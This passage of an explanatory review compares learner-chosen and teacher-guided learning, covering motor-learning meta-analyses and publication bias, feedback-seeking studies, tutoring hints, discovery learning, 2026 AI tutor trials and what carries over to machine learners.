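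Starting with guidance can also do harm. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching narrows the possibilities a child considers, "for better and for worse". In their experiments, preschoolers who were taught one function of a toy explored it less than other children and discovered fewer of its other functions. A child can reasonably assume that a teacher who knows the toy would have pointed out anything else worth knowing.

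MacDonald and Frank also cite evidence for the opposite order. Students sometimes benefit more from a lesson if they have first struggled with the problem on their own, and adults learned new words better when they first chose what to study and then had it chosen for them. In the word task, people may have developed memory strategies they could reuse later. Such strategies don't help with sorting antennas, which depends more on testing the right case at the right moment.

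### Asking for feedback on a throw

The closest parallel to a learner that decides when to request feedback comes from research on physical skills. In a 1997 experiment by Janelle and colleagues, 48 people practised throwing tennis balls at a target with their weaker hand. One group could ask for feedback whenever they wanted. When they did, an experimenter showed them a video of the throw, pointed out the most important error and told them how to fix it. Each person in a second, "yoked" group was paired with someone in the first group and got the same kind of feedback after the same throws. A third group got feedback after every five throws, and a fourth saw only where the ball landed.

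In a later test without feedback, the people who had chosen when to get it threw more accurately and with better form than all the other groups. Dozens of experiments followed in which learners made choices about feedback, difficulty, the amount of practice and even the colour of golf balls. Reviewers concluded that choice generally improves learning, and researchers recommended it for medical training, physiotherapy and music lessons.

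McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) tested that conclusion in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*. They combined 52 results, covering 2,061 people, from experiments with a yoked group and a test at least a day after practice. They also searched for unpublished theses and estimated how much selective publication had distorted the average.

| Experiments | Benefit of choosing, in standard deviations |
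|---|---|
| All | 0.44 |
| Published | 0.54 |
| Unpublished | 0.00 |
| All, corrected for selective publication | 0.11 |
| Four with plans registered in advance | 0.02 |

The average chooser would do better than 67% of the yoked group if the benefit were 0.44, but better than only 54% if it were 0.11, which is close to the 50% expected if choosing made no difference. According to the model used for the correction, a statistically nonsignificant result was only an estimated 6% as likely to reach the analysis as a significant one.

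The size of the experiments helps to explain the distortion. Half of them had 36 people or fewer. If 36 people split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups is statistically significant only if it reaches about

2.03 × √(2/18) = 0.68 standard deviations.

An experiment of this size will usually miss a true benefit of 0.11. Any significant benefit it does find will be overestimated at least sixfold. Journals that publish mainly significant results will therefore report large benefits, even if every researcher is honest. McKay and colleagues calculate that a two-group experiment would need about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.11.

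They don't rule out a useful benefit. Their corrections rest on assumptions about how results were selected, and they consider a true average of up to about 0.26 compatible with the data. The registered experiments are better evidence because their researchers committed to an analysis beforehand, but there were only four. In a follow-up, McKay and colleagues (2023) again concluded that selective reporting and small samples had substantially exaggerated the benefit.

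Even a reliable benefit from choosing feedback wouldn't show that the student should choose instead of the teacher, because the yoked partner gets feedback on whichever throws another student requested it for. No coach would deliberately give feedback that way. McKay and colleagues point out that an instructor can adapt to the situation and draw on experience, and they think self-controlled practice is unlikely to do better than practice under such guidance.

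The antenna experiments may have had stronger results because participants who designed their own antennas could test specific ideas, and so controlled what they learned about. The tennis players controlled only when they received feedback, and the experimenter decided what to say. Choosing content may therefore help learners more than choosing timing, although the two groups of experiments differ in many other ways.

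### Students who ask for criticism

Students can also choose what kind of feedback they get. *Posterlet* (Cutumisu, Blair and colleagues, 2015) describes a computer game in which students design posters, ask for criticism or praise, and then decide whether to revise their work. In research that Cutumisu (2017) summarises, students who more often chose criticism learned more, in the game and outside it.

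Many students rarely choose critical feedback. *Learning Choices Predict High-School Students' Memory for Critical Feedback* sorted 92 students by their choices in a game, and half fell into a group that seldom asked for criticism or revised a poster. Students who most need to hear about their mistakes may avoid asking.

The link between criticism and learning doesn't prove that criticism helps, because stronger or more confident students may be more willing to ask for it. A yoked version of the game avoids this problem by letting some college students choose their feedback and giving others the same amounts of praise and criticism in the same order. According to 1Cademy's summary of the experiment, *The Effect of Choosing Versus Receiving Feedback on College Students' Performance*, students who chose more criticism and revised more made better posters. Among those who had no choice, more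 criticism was associated with a worse score on the test afterwards.

The second result is more informative because each student in the yoked group got as much criticism as someone else had asked for, so the recipient's own ability or confidence can't easily explain the link. Unrequested criticism may discourage people, distract them from the task, or come when they can't use it. Discouragement would apply only to people, but poor timing could also affect a machine that receives a correction before it has learned enough to benefit from it.

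### Hints, control and discovery

Tutoring programs often let students decide when they need help. In *Limitations of Student Control*, Aleven and Koedinger (2000) examined how high-school students used a geometry program that offered two forms of help. Students could look up a rule in a glossary or ask for a series of hints, which became more specific until the last one practically gave the answer. They rarely opened the glossary. They waited a long time before asking for a hint, then tended to skip to the most specific one.

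These students chose both the timing and the form of help, and they chose badly for learning geometry, although skipping to the last hint was a sensible way to finish the exercise. Aleven and Koedinger proposed that the program should also monitor how students ask for help and coach them on it, so that students would still choose but be better informed.

Studies of learner control in general have found little benefit. *Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology* (Karich, Burns and Maki, 2014) combined 18 studies of programs that gave students control over features such as pace, order or content, and found an average benefit of 0.05 standard deviations. Even with an average near zero, some choices could help and others do harm.

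Research on discovery learning compares more guidance with less. Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, combined 164 studies and separated two versions of discovery:

- Students who had to discover the material without help learned less than students who received explicit instruction, by 0.38 standard deviations.
- Students who explored with help, such as feedback or worked examples, learned more than students taught in other ways, by 0.30.

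*Meta-Analysis of Inquiry-Based Learning* (Lazonder and Harmsen, 2016) covered only students who were already investigating something for themselves. Those who got guidance learned 0.50 standard deviations more than those who got less or none. Brod, in a commentary on active learning in schools, considers the research as a whole and calls the effects of inquiry-based teaching on students' performance "mixed and underwhelming".

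The type of guidance also matters. Martella, Klahr and Li taught elementary-school students to design simple experiments, where the main lesson is to change one thing at a time. They compared four ways of getting students actively involved, and students learned more from the more direct ones. Students need the same skill to choose good examples for themselves, and Cakmak and Thomaz's human teachers found it difficult. Students seem to need to learn how to ask questions before they benefit much from the freedom to ask them.

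A guided student may still pick every experiment while a teacher suggests what to look for, so comparing guided with unguided students is different from comparing a teacher's choice with a student's. The results favour shared control over leaving students alone, but they don't show how much the teacher should decide.

### AI tutors in schools

Three trials of AI tutors in 2026 had very different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress in the country. Stronger students gained the most.

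In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, students had an AI tutor available while they practised on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. The students seldom used the tutor. At a US university, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

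None of the trials varied who chose how the AI tutor was used, so they don't show that it works when a teacher directs its use and fails when students decide for themselves. The trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee also differed in the tutor, the lessons, the students and what the students would otherwise have been doing. A direct test would give the same tutor to every class and decide at random which teachers schedule its use and which leave it to the students.

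The Tennessee trial illustrates a practical problem with relying on learners to ask for help. A tutoring program can't help students who never open it, however good its answers are. Aleven and Koedinger saw a milder version of this problem in students who put off asking for hints.

### From students to machines

Some of the benefit that students get from choosing can't carry over to a machine, because a program doesn't pay more attention when it makes the choice itself. Suppose a developer copies a program exactly, including its random settings, and trains the copy on the examples that the original selected, in the same order. The copy will learn exactly what the original learned, so a yoked experiment with these two learners would show no benefit from choosing.

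*Enhanced memory as a common effect of active learning* (Markant, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2016) reviews evidence that people remember material better when they control how they study it. This advantage appears even when they only press a button to move to the next item, probably because they can wait until they are paying attention. A program's attention doesn't lapse, so this benefit is not a reason to let a program set its own pace.

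The benefit of examples that fit one learner's current guess can carry over to another learner, but a yoked program that started with different guesses might gain much less than the program that chose the examples. Developers who use answers to one model's questions to train another should check whether those answers still help more than answers to randomly chosen questions.

Like the students, machines can have difficulty identifying what they haven't learned. Calculating information gain lets a machine take earlier answers into account and test more than two possibilities at a time, but it doesn't help if the right possibility is missing from the machine's list.

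That is a general reason to start with guidance and leave questions until later, since a teacher's first examples can show the learner possibilities it would not have considered. But a program that assumes its teacher has shown it everything important will stop looking too early, as the preschoolers did with the toy. This is another reason to take examples at face value, as Milli and Dragan's literal robot did.

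When the learner is a machine, motivation and fatigue affect the person teaching it. If people demonstrate more carefully when they have chosen to demonstrate, that is a reason to let the teacher choose the form of feedback, whether or not the teacher picks the most informative one. Researchers could measure this effect with a yoked experiment on teachers. One group would choose freely among demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, and each person in a second group would have to give the same forms in the same order as a partner in the first. Any difference in how well the two groups' machines learned would come from the teachers. In a third group, the machine would request the form, which would show whether its calculation leads to better learning than the person's choice.
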